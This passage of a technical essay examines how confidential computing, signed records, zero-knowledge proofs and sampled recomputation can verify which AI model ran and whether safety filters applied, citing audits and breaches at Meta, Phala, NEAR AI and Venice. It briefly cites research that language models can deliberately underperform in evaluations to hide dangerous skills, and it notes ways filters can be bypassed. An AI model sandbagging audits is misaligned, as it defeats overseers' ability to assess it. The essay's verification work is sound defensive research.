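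Finally, WhatsApp's attestation reports contained no nonce, a seemingly elementary part of attestation. An attacker who had once extracted a machine's keys could have saved its report, set up a false server anywhere and presented the report to every user who connected. A break that should have exposed one session would have become permanent. After reviewers asked for a nonce, Meta began including a random number from the phone's side of the connection in each report.

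Four more issues had a high rating. In one, the app did not check which of Meta's logs an approval came from, so an engineer could have registered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log. In another, the machines that run the models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta fixed both.

Meta only partly fixed the other two. The first is that the attestation proved a genuine AMD chip had signed it, but not that the chip belonged to Meta, so someone who had extracted the key from a chip elsewhere might have passed as one of Meta's servers. Meta now records each machine's identity when it first enrols it and publishes hashes of the chips' certificates. Outsiders can use that list to look for chips publicly known to be compromised, but they can't confirm where a chip came from or what happened to it before enrolment. The second is that nobody outside Meta can rebuild the images from source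 code. Trail of Bits writes in its summary that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, which is slightly more favourable to Meta than the status list in the full report.

Meta left eight issues of low or informational severity unfixed and gave a reason for each. One issue is that an observer might learn something from the length of a model's output. Another is that someone who records encrypted traffic today might be able to read it with a future quantum computer. A third is that the system depends on Cloudflare to keep the release log honestly. Hess and colleagues rated this last issue informational, but it probably matters more to outside auditors, who rely on the log.

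### A second review, and a flaw reported later

NCC Group reviewed the same service in the first half of 2025, with nearly twice the effort. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work. Meta fixed 16 of them, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development.

They consider three findings the most notable. Two of these are also on Trail of Bits' list. One is that Meta itself distributed keys that should have come from a third party. The other, which Trail of Bits rated only informational, is that an old image with known vulnerabilities could have stayed valid indefinitely. The third finding has no direct counterpart among the titles of Trail of Bits' 28 issues. The hypervisor could have added network connections to the virtual machine, and private data might have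 left through them. Two experienced teams working on the same system in the same months thus disagreed about what was serious, and each probably found problems that the other missed.

Neither firm claimed to have found everything. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. All seven allowed an attacker to make a client verify a legitimate server and then encrypt its data to a compromised one. SC Media lists WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems. The attack works because attestation establishes which software is running but not on which machine, so it's related to the machine identity issue that Meta had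 only partly fixed.

The work by NCC Group on Google's system and by Dittmar and colleagues on Apple's likewise found weaknesses away from the chips themselves.

Trail of Bits concluded that the defects in WhatsApp's system were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in the TEE model, and that other services were likely to repeat them. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives some support for that prediction. It reports that an audit of six TEE-based AI systems found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, a client's verification could succeed without evidence that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same computation.

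### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The smaller private inference services have had much less professional review. Andrew Miller, who reviews such services as a volunteer, reported in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (November 2026) that the only professional audit of their software was the firm zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in TEEs. The services of NEAR AI, Phala and Venice all depend on dstack. Volunteers have done the rest of the reviewing, using the published code and the attestations.

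The first incident began with a test that needed no access to code. HD Moore of the security company Dragos put "canary tokens", fake secrets with no legitimate use, into prompts and sent them to AI providers. Any later attempt to use one of these secrets shows that the prompt was leaked or misused. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that two million of these prompts revealed breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and cases where providers ignored a customer's zero-data-retention setting.

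Many customers reach such providers through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to dozens of them. According to *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. It withdrew some labels only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter is now adapting Moore's method to run continuously and examining network paths to find providers that pass requests on to third parties.

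Kang describes two related cases from the same period. The software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had retained data after agreeing by contract not to. The model developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from customers' prompts and later opened them, including links from requests that OpenRouter had marked for zero retention. These cases are good evidence that a contract alone doesn't guarantee deletion, although neither tested a TEE.

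A canary, a fake secret planted in a prompt, is stronger evidence when someone uses it than when no one does. A thief may never use it, and a provider could store prompts for years without anyone touching them. If someone does use it, the tester knows that the prompt leaked but may not know where, since several companies can handle one request. Still, it's one of the few tests that customers can run themselves on a provider that publishes nothing.

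### Phala: a server in developer mode

Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

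Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic passed through software in a developer mode. Juraj Bednar, a Slovak programmer who audited the chain behind Venice's encrypted service, had noted something similar. His *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes a gateway operated by Phala that ran a development version of dstack and allowed debugging logs that could expose fragments of failed requests. An administrator's login key might also have been present, and the attestation did not show whether one was.

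Phala lost most of its traffic because of the incident. OpenRouter had sent it between 40 and 75 billion tokens (word fragments) a day in the month before November 11, and has sent none since. Miller points out that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens, so they are overrepresented among the three providers that it removed. But only one of the three was TEE-based, which is too few to show whether TEE services are more or less secure than others.

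### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the protected machine

NEAR AI had the protection switched on, but its *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on its servers. The flaw let the attacker run code on one inference server and move on to other systems. On November 8 the attacker could have observed requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

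NEAR AI also confirmed that the attacker took account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, including their chat histories. The agents were on an older system outside the TEE, so confidential computing would not be expected to protect them. The exposure of confidential requests is more instructive, because an attacker who controls a program inside the TEE can read any prompt that program can read.

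Miller traces the attack to a combination of mistakes. SGLang has administrative functions that an operator is supposed to protect with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration did not set one. NEAR AI's proxy, which filters requests before they reach SGLang, should still have kept outsiders away from these functions, but a flaw in the proxy let a request through.

All the relevant configuration was public. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every image NEAR AI had released since July, dozens in total. Its reviews noted in August that the administrative functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. By its own account, teemoon missed that one of these functions could run code and that the proxy had a security flaw. On its own, the missing password looked like a minor weakness, because the proxy seemed to block access.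 The missing password had been on public record for at least two months when the attacker used it.

Attestation worked correctly throughout. A customer who checked it would have received accurate evidence that the server was running the published software, which contained the flaw.

### Venice: an encryption flaw that four reviews missed

Venice resells inference from other companies and offers an end-to-end encrypted tier, in which only the user and the protected machine should be able to read a conversation. In November 2026 a researcher who goes by KTibow reported a flaw in this tier. The protected machine encrypts its answer with a key that the user's software sends with the request. The key travelled in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's own server rewrote in transit. A Venice insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could have substituted their own key and read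 the answers.

Miller counts four volunteer reviews of the same code since March that missed this flaw, including Miller's own and two by Bednar. If each review had independently had an even chance of spotting it, all four would have missed it only one time in 16. It seems more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot, which a fifth review of the same kind might well have had too. Perhaps they concentrated on whether the protected machine was genuine and paid less attention to what travelled around it.

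NEAR AI, not Venice, had designed the format, and Phala still supported it as an older option. Companies that use the same open-source components share the cost of a good review, but they also share any flaw that goes unnoticed.

In these three cases, nobody reported an attacker breaking the chip's isolation or forging an attestation. Phala had turned the protection off, NEAR AI had a vulnerable program running inside it, and Venice's message format left part of the exchange outside it. This suggests that reviewers' time is currently best spent checking configuration, software and message formats. It doesn't show that the hardware is unbreakable, since an attacker who can get in through a missing password has no need to attack the chip.

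### Why careful reviewers miss things

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of software. Reviewers have to check the operating system inside the virtual machine and everything the host passes into the virtual machine, from device descriptions to configuration files. Hess and colleagues found several flaws at the boundary between the two and recommended that reviewers keep checking it even after Meta's repairs.

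Most of the code also comes from third parties. Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded the system's many dependencies from their review, and Hess and colleagues did not comprehensively analyse the open-source software that ran the models. NEAR AI's breach happened in this layer of software. Providers also don't always install the latest version of a component. Meta kept a release of the encryption library OpenSSL with a known low-severity flaw because the newest release slowed its system considerably and Meta saw no practical way to exploit the flaw.

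Code can also change faster than reviewers can examine it. Trail of Bits' main review took four weeks, while Meta's approval of a virtual machine image lasts three weeks before it has to be renewed. A full review that long could finish after the image's approval had expired. Reviewers can save time by reading only what changed, but a small change can make an old and apparently harmless weakness exploitable. A review may also take place before some features exist. Meta's log filter, which now limits what text can leave the machine, was still a proposal in early 2025, and Hess and colleagues did not review its implementation.

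Without reproducible builds, reviewers can also miss a change to the compiled program. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer could have put a slightly weakened bootloader into an otherwise legitimate release. At the time, Meta stored the bootloader as a finished binary and had no automated process for building it. The altered version would have behaved normally in tests, and its hash would have gone into the public log with everyone's approval.

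Meta publishes hashes of its model weights and prompts but shows the contents only to contracted reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements. Hess and colleagues found two defects in how the system handled these private files. The hash did not cover the files' names, so an insider might have rearranged them unnoticed, and a failed check did not stop the service from starting. Meta fixed the second defect but not the first, arguing that the files cannot bring unmeasured code into the machine. The public could hardly have found either defect without access to the files. Meta chose and paid the reviewers who have that access, and agreed the scope of their work.

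### Smaller images, better build records and continuous checking

Some of the remedies are ordinary engineering. Trail of Bits believes many of the issues it found would have come up in negative testing, which means deliberately giving a system bad inputs to check that it rejects them. For example, sending an old attestation to the WhatsApp app would have revealed the missing nonce.

Removing software from the image also helps, because reviewers have less code to check. Hess and colleagues recommended stripping unneeded modules from the operating system, and Meta now blocks input and output ports that are not on an approved list. If NEAR AI had been able to remove SGLang's administrative functions from its servers, the missing password would not have mattered. But the program that runs the model has to stay, and it is among the most complicated parts.

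After the review, Meta set up automated builds that produce build provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a program. The builds also list the exact version and hash of each open-source component. This makes it much harder for one engineer to insert an altered file unnoticed. So far this mainly benefits Meta, because it runs the build system and outsiders still can't reproduce the full images. Hess and colleagues also recommended that Meta require approval from two separate teams before publishing a hash and set a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it for inspection.

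Bednar's audit found that the gateway compiled its code each time it started, partly from a stored cache, instead of running a prebuilt program with a known hash. Even a perfect record of the source code on GitHub would therefore not have established what ran. Despite this and the other gaps, Bednar judged the evidence substantially better than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs.

Continuous review helps reviewers keep up with frequent releases. Besides teemoon's review of each new image, Miller runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what the companies claim. Automated checks like the dashboard's are good at detecting an unknown hash or a missing certificate, but they are less likely to detect that two harmless-looking weaknesses can be combined, as happened at NEAR AI.

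A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report security flaws, would reward that kind of discovery. Someone who wants the payment has a reason to continue past the first weakness and show that it can be exploited. Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bounty that covers this software. He seems to mean the smaller services, as Meta has published payment guidelines for flaws in Private Processing. To make such a programme useful, Hess and colleagues urged Meta to release tools that would let researchers download an image, run it on a public cloud and compare its measurement with the log. The need is becoming more urgent because, according to Miller, AI tools now help both researchers and attackers.

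### Proving that a program cannot keep prompts

All these methods may miss mistakes. Formal verification attempts to prove mathematically that a program has a stated property in every possible run, within a precise model of how the program and machine behave. On December 7, 2026, Daniel Kang, whose research group is at the University of Illinois, announced Confine, which applies formal verification to zero data retention. Confine consists of two separate systems.

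The first, Verity, is an inference service that the researchers designed for verification. It runs a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers proved that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. They also verified controls on how the service reuses private memory.

A conventional check for memory errors is not enough to establish the first of these properties. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in a cache. Suppose Alice asks about a medical record and the service then reuses the same memory for Bob. If Alice's entries remain there and the program reads them by mistake, they could influence Bob's answer. The check would find nothing wrong, because every memory access is valid.

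The second system, Bastion, uses llama2.c, an existing compact inference program written in C, without modifying it. A proof about the compiled version shows that it can't create, change or delete any file, and that it can write output only to one designated private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the supported layout of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Because it covers the compiled program, the result doesn't depend on that program matching the source code that people read.

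Bastion's guarantee is narrower than Verity's. It restricts where the output can go but does not establish that the output is the correct result of running the model. Any program that reads from the private channel could still store what it receives, so it needs its own review or proof.

Both results assume, without proving, that the hardware isolates the program and identifies it correctly, that the client checks the attestation against a list of approved software before sending anything, and that the mathematical model matches what the real machine does. A proof of this kind would not have helped a customer whose request went to Phala's server in developer mode, unless the customer's software had detected the mode and refused to connect. It might well have helped in the other two cases. NEAR AI's software could run an outsider's code, so an attempt to prove otherwise would have failed,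 and the failure might have exposed the flaw. Verity's rule that an answer must return through the requesting client's own channel would probably have excluded Venice's replaceable key.

The remaining obstacle is the scale of SGLang and vLLM, which are far larger than llama2.c and serve many users at once. WhatsApp's service adopted vLLM after its review. Both programs also change frequently, and a proof about one compiled version does not automatically apply to the next.

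## Can the same evidence show which model ran, and on what input?

A provider can keep every prompt secret and still run a different model from the one it advertises. A smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and the customer receives only text. Attestation can expose this swap only if the signed evidence covers the model and the request as well as the software that handles them.

### Why the answers don't give the model away

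Quantization is probably the hardest substitution to notice. It stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster, while its answers hardly change. It is a normal way to cut costs if the provider discloses it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect undisclosed quantization.

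Researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their quantized versions. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier classifiers had reached about 98% when telling different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself produced at most a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction from the provider could usually change that answer. Benchmarks didn't help much either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in an 8-bit version.

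A provider can also substitute another model only some of the time. One statistical test compares a large batch of answers with a batch from the genuine model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each token is more sensitive, but many services don't disclose them. The auditor also needs a reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the model is proprietary.

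Tests of this kind do catch cruder swaps. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites LLMmap, a method that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed the identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs, so some published results may come from a different model than the one named.

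A failed test doesn't prove deception, because honest providers also use settings that change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several legitimate causes, including temperature (which controls how random word choice is), repetition penalties and default system prompts. Its test looks for individual answers that remain unusual after allowing for a shift in the whole batch. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence of a model's identity, not proof. Passing such a test is even weaker evidence, since the provider can change models the next day.

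### How a signed record ties the answer to the model

A TEE lets the auditor identify the model without inferring it from its answers. The chip measures the server software at start-up, usually before the weights are loaded. The measured software then hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes this for a proprietary model on an open-source server. The auditor never sees the weights, but trusts the reported hash because the server's code is open to read.

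For each request, the same software can hash the prompt and the answer and sign them together with the hash of the weights. *KNOX* (2026) proposes such a record and adds the GPU's attestation to it. In simplified form, the record is

D = Sign(H(weights) ‖ H(input) ‖ H(output) ‖ nonce)

where H is a hash function and the signing key belongs to software that the chip has attested. Changing any of the hashes later would invalidate the signature. If the hardware and the reviewed code work as expected, the auditor can conclude that this output came from these weights on this input, which is what makes a declaration accurate.

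The hash of a secret model means little on its own. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's advertised name as an alias for one fixed hash. A customer can then check that "Model M" is the same file as last month, and an auditor can check that it is the file that passed a given test. A provider that replaced the model would have to show a new hash.

The record must also cover the whole input, including the system prompt and the earlier conversation, because nobody could verify the answer from the user's latest message alone. A hash can reveal a short input, since anyone who suspects that the prompt was "Am I pregnant?" can hash that sentence and compare the result with the record. To prevent this, the software can add a secret random value to the input before hashing and reveal that value only to people entitled to check the record.

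Gloria Z describes two mistakes that would let a different model pass verification without anyone breaking the hash function. The first is to leave the arrangement of the weights open, perhaps to conceal the model's architecture. Suppose a provider hashes all the weights as one long list. Twelve numbers in that list could form a table with three rows or a table with four. Both tables would have the same hash, but models using them would calculate different results.

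The second mistake is to check too early in the loading process. A server might hash the original 16-bit file and then quantize the weights to 4 bits on the way to the GPU. The hash would correctly identify the file on disk, but the user would get output from a different model. It is safer to hash the weights in the form the GPU will use, along with their layout and number format. Otherwise the measurement has to include the conversion code and its settings.

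### Attestable Audits: from a test result to the model that users reach

Once the model has a reliable hash, an auditor can attach a test result to that hash. But the provider usually doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over test questions that the provider could train the model on. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-stage process in which both sides send their secrets to a TEE.

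1. The provider encrypts its model and sends it to a TEE, which quantizes it. The TEE publishes an attestation with the hashes of the original and the quantized version. This stage is optional, and the prototype needed it because its enclaves had too little memory for the original.
2. The provider uploads the quantized model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. Each first checks the TEE's attestation. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the test code from interfering with the measurements, and releases a single overall score. A public transparency log receives an attestation that links the model, the test and the score.
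3. Another TEE serves users. It downloads the attestations from the log and includes them in its own. It then hashes the model that the provider loads, and shuts down if the hash isn't the expected one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

A user who received a harmful answer could show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced the answer. Schnabl and colleagues give a similar example, in which the operator of a self-driving car could show in court after an accident that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

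In the paper's pseudocode, the second stage signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the text describes the score as bound to them. An implementation has to sign all three, since otherwise the operator could publish a better score next to a genuine attestation. The first stage's attestation proves that the small model was made from the large one, but a provider that audits the small model and serves the large one still relies on the two behaving alike.

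The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed 16-bit model on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
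| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself probably had no effect on accuracy. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so 51.4% and 52.6% are statistically indistinguishable. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the larger gap between these scores and the GPU's to precision and to how much text the model could process at once. The enclave's 51.4% counts as wrong every answer that the test program couldn't parse. Excluding those answers, the model scored 57.4%.

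Cost was the bigger problem. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's stated figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor, not the enclave, with the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. Most of the extra cost and time comes from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves could not use in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues expected an implementation on protected GPUs to be far cheaper.

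### The same idea on a protected GPU

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100. When the system evaluates a model, it signs the hashes of the model, the test questions, the score and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), together with the GPU's attestation. For a chat, it signs the prompt, the answer and the whole conversation so far. It can also attest to training, so an auditor could follow a chain of records from the training data through fine-tuning to a single answer.

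Training data and test questions may be too large to keep in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls. If the program hashed the whole file first and read individual records later, the operator could swap a record in between. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. This creates a new difficulty, because training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash instead:

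MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns it into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. A product is the same in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't change the result. Including the record's number reveals when an operator returns record 7 but the program requested record 5.

The measurements add little time to long tasks. They raised the time to evaluate Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes with the questions in memory, and from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes with the questions on disk. For a single inference task, however, the time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because the system spent 27 seconds hashing 15 GB of weights. A simulated session of 50 prompts needed only one such hash, and its total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. The paper reports the last two increases as 66% and 11% of the total time with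 the measurements, but they are 198% and 13% of the time without them.

A production server would avoid most of this by hashing the weights once at start-up, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes. Each request would then need only a hash of its text and a signature. The auditor has to confirm from the code that nothing can replace the weights in the GPU's memory after they are hashed.

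The comparison leaves out the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the baseline already ran in a protected virtual machine. Cai and colleagues measured that overhead separately for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 and found that throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Together, the two results suggest that signed records would add little overhead to a busy service that already offers private inference.

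The largest model in these GPU tests had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits on one GPU and leave training across several machines for future work. They checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and found that a dishonest host could not forge or replay the evidence. The analysis assumes the hardware is secure and excludes physical attacks.

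### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can link an answer to a model without relying on a chip maker's keys. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and then attaches a proof to a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, called FlashProve, as a possible tool for verifying compliance with agreements on the pace of AI development.

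Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, a system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

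| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time, as a multiple of running the model | 71–93 | 41–50 |
| Size of one proof | about 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Part of the answer checked | one token by default, all tokens optionally | all tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | yes | no |

The slowdown multiples for FlashProve (Song 2026, in *FlashProve-Next*) and Sable (Solberg) aren't directly comparable. Song compares the proving time per GPU with a fast eight-GPU server that only has to read the text, while Solberg's baseline is Sable's own inference program. Both slowdowns are now less than a factor of 100, whereas Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 of several orders of magnitude. That is still far too slow for proving every request to a popular service, but a provider could prove a small share of them.

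Both systems prove calculations done in whole numbers, but AI services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results along the way. The provider must therefore serve the whole-number version of the model, or the proof will cover a slightly different model from the one that answered. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the normal version at 86.3% of positions. On two newer models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on a knowledge test and a mathematics test, so the different tokens didn't make it much less capable.

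A proof doesn't by itself make the service private, because the provider needs the prompt in readable form to run the model and construct the proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) also points out that a proof shows consistency with the committed weights but does not measure how much computation the provider did. This matters for declarations, which are supposed to state the computation as well as the output.

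### Recomputing a random sample

An auditor can also have some of the declared work rerun and compare the results. In the version Gloria Z outlines, the provider first commits to its declarations, for example in a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks some at random. The provider shows that each was part of the original commitment and reruns it inside a TEE, so the auditor doesn't need to see the prompt or the weights. The commitment has to come first because a provider that knew the selection in advance could make only those entries accurate.

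If a fraction f of the declarations are false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The chance that k independent checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of declarations are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false declaration. At that rate, 300 checks are enough whether the provider handles a million requests a day or a billion. The auditor needs more checks when false declarations are rarer. If only 0.1% are false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks, and the auditor would almost certainly miss a single false entry among a million.

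Counting declarations can also mislead, because one long run may use as much computation as thousands of short ones. An auditor who cares about computation should sample runs in proportion to their declared size. Random checks can't find workloads that the provider never declared, so finding those requires other evidence.

The formula assumes that each check gives a clear answer, but numerical variation makes a clear answer difficult to get. The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is processing.

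These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, one can change which token the model picks. The model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may change too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial services with random sampling turned off, and compared the answers with those from their own copies of the two models. The answers never matched exactly, so an auditor who required identical text would accuse honest providers.

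One remedy is to record the exact conditions of the original run, including the chip type, software version and grouping of requests, and reproduce them. Inference can be repeated bit for bit if all of these are fixed, but operators generally prioritize speed in production. Another remedy is to feed the recorded answer back into the model and check whether each token was a plausible choice at its position. One changed token then doesn't disrupt the comparison of later tokens, but the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate, because too strict a limit fails honest runs and too loose a limit may let a lightly quantized model pass.

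In the example above, if a check detects a false declaration only half the time, the probability that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95% to about 78%. If 1% of honest runs fail the comparison, the same 300 checks will also produce about three false alarms.

Researchers have proposed checks that take less computation because they examine parts of a run instead of repeating all of it. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider commits to the model's intermediate results, and verifiers recalculate them at positions nobody could predict. Song's design combines this approach with zero-knowledge proofs, so the public can check a sample without seeing the weights. By default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, because it aims to catch providers that replace the whole model. Since the provider's committed record determines which parts are sampled, a dishonest provider could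 keep preparing new records until one escaped detection. To make that impractical, the design takes 315 samples per response at the default tolerance, even though seven would catch cheating on half the computation more than 99% of the time in a single attempt. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number to 2,073.

Recomputation also conflicts with deletion, because the private services described earlier delete the prompt after answering, and nobody can repeat the run without it. A TEE could keep an encrypted copy until the selection is made, or choose some requests at random and rerun them immediately on a second machine. The first option weakens the promise not to retain prompts, and the second makes the auditor depend on attested code for the selection. Recomputation is therefore most useful as a second safeguard in case someone breaks a TEE, or for tasks such as internal research,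 where no customer has been promised deletion.

### A true record of a weak test

Even if every record is genuine, an audit score is only as informative as the benchmark behind it. Schnabl and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B at three levels of compression outside the enclave. Out of 500 prompts, the 2-bit version gave toxic answers to 10 (2.0%), the 4-bit version to 12 (2.4%) and the 8-bit version to 11 (2.2%). These differences are too small to rank them. But the 2-bit version was visibly damaged, and gave unusable answers on MMLU more often than the other two. An attested toxicity score would be accurate, but it would be slightly better for the most damaged model than for the others.

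Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also keeps the public from judging the test. Users of Attestable Audits see a score and the hash of a test, so they have to rely on the regulator who approved the test to know whether it covers anything they care about.

The model may also behave differently in use than during the audit. The same weights can give different answers with another system prompt, with access to tools or after a long conversation. An auditor can test some of these conditions, and the signed record can show which system prompt the service used, but no benchmark covers every conversation. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, for instance by hiding a dangerous skill. The hash would not reveal this, because it would be the same during the test and afterwards.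 Signed answers that users choose to disclose might reveal it, because they show what the audited model did when nobody was testing it.

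## Can it show that safety and access rules were applied?

The hash of a model doesn't show whether the provider filtered a request before the model answered it, or checked that the user was allowed to ask. To confirm that these rules were applied, an auditor needs evidence about the rest of a request's path through the server. A provider can supply this evidence by writing each rule into the attested program that handles requests.

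If a rule requires a safety classifier to check every prompt, the provider can write a gateway program that decrypts each prompt, runs the classifier, and forwards the prompt to the model only if it passes. The chip hashes the gateway along with the rest of the virtual machine. An auditor requests an attestation, compares its hash with that of the release that reviewers examined, and relies on the reviewers' finding that no request can reach the model by another route.

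That finding takes the most work. Gloria Z points out that a program can be present on a machine without ever being run. Reviewers have to check that only the gateway can decrypt prompts, that the model accepts connections only from the gateway, and that the gateway rejects requests if the classifier has crashed. They also have to check that the measurement covers the filter's settings. For example, if the classifier scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and the gateway blocks scores above a threshold, an operator can disable the filter by setting the threshold to 1. At NEAR AI, an attacker's request got past a proxy that was supposed to stop it, and an attested safety filter could fail in the same way.

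### Models, filters, access and logs

A rule that allows only approved models is the easiest to enforce, because the program just has to hash the weights it loads and check the hash against a list. If the list is part of the measured image, each newly approved model requires a new release. A provider could avoid this by loading a signed list at start-up, but the auditor would then have to check who can sign it and when old versions expire.

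The comparison also detects fine-tuning, further training that can remove the refusals a developer built into a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and found that fine-tuning defeats controls inside the model, but not necessarily those on the platform around it.

Safety filters are more complicated. A provider may run one classifier on the prompt, another on the answer and, for an agent that uses tools, another on each proposed action. Reviewers have to confirm that the program holds back text until the classifier has passed it, which is harder when a service sends its answer word by word. The classifier is usually a model too, so its weights also need a hash.

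To apply access rules, the server has to learn something about who is asking. Gloria Z suggests requiring either a signature from an authorisation module or a zero-knowledge proof of age from an outside identity checker. The identity checker could examine the user's documents once and sign a credential that contains the date of birth. The user's phone would then prove that it holds such a credential with a date at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or a name. The attested program would reject requests without a valid proof, and nobody would have to link an identity document to a conversation. The proof can't show who is holding the phone, so a teenager could use a parent's.

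ChatGPT's age rule is less exact. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes estimating a user's age, applying the under-18 settings when the estimate is uncertain, and letting adults verify their age. Attestation could show that the system estimated a user's age, but not that the estimate was correct.

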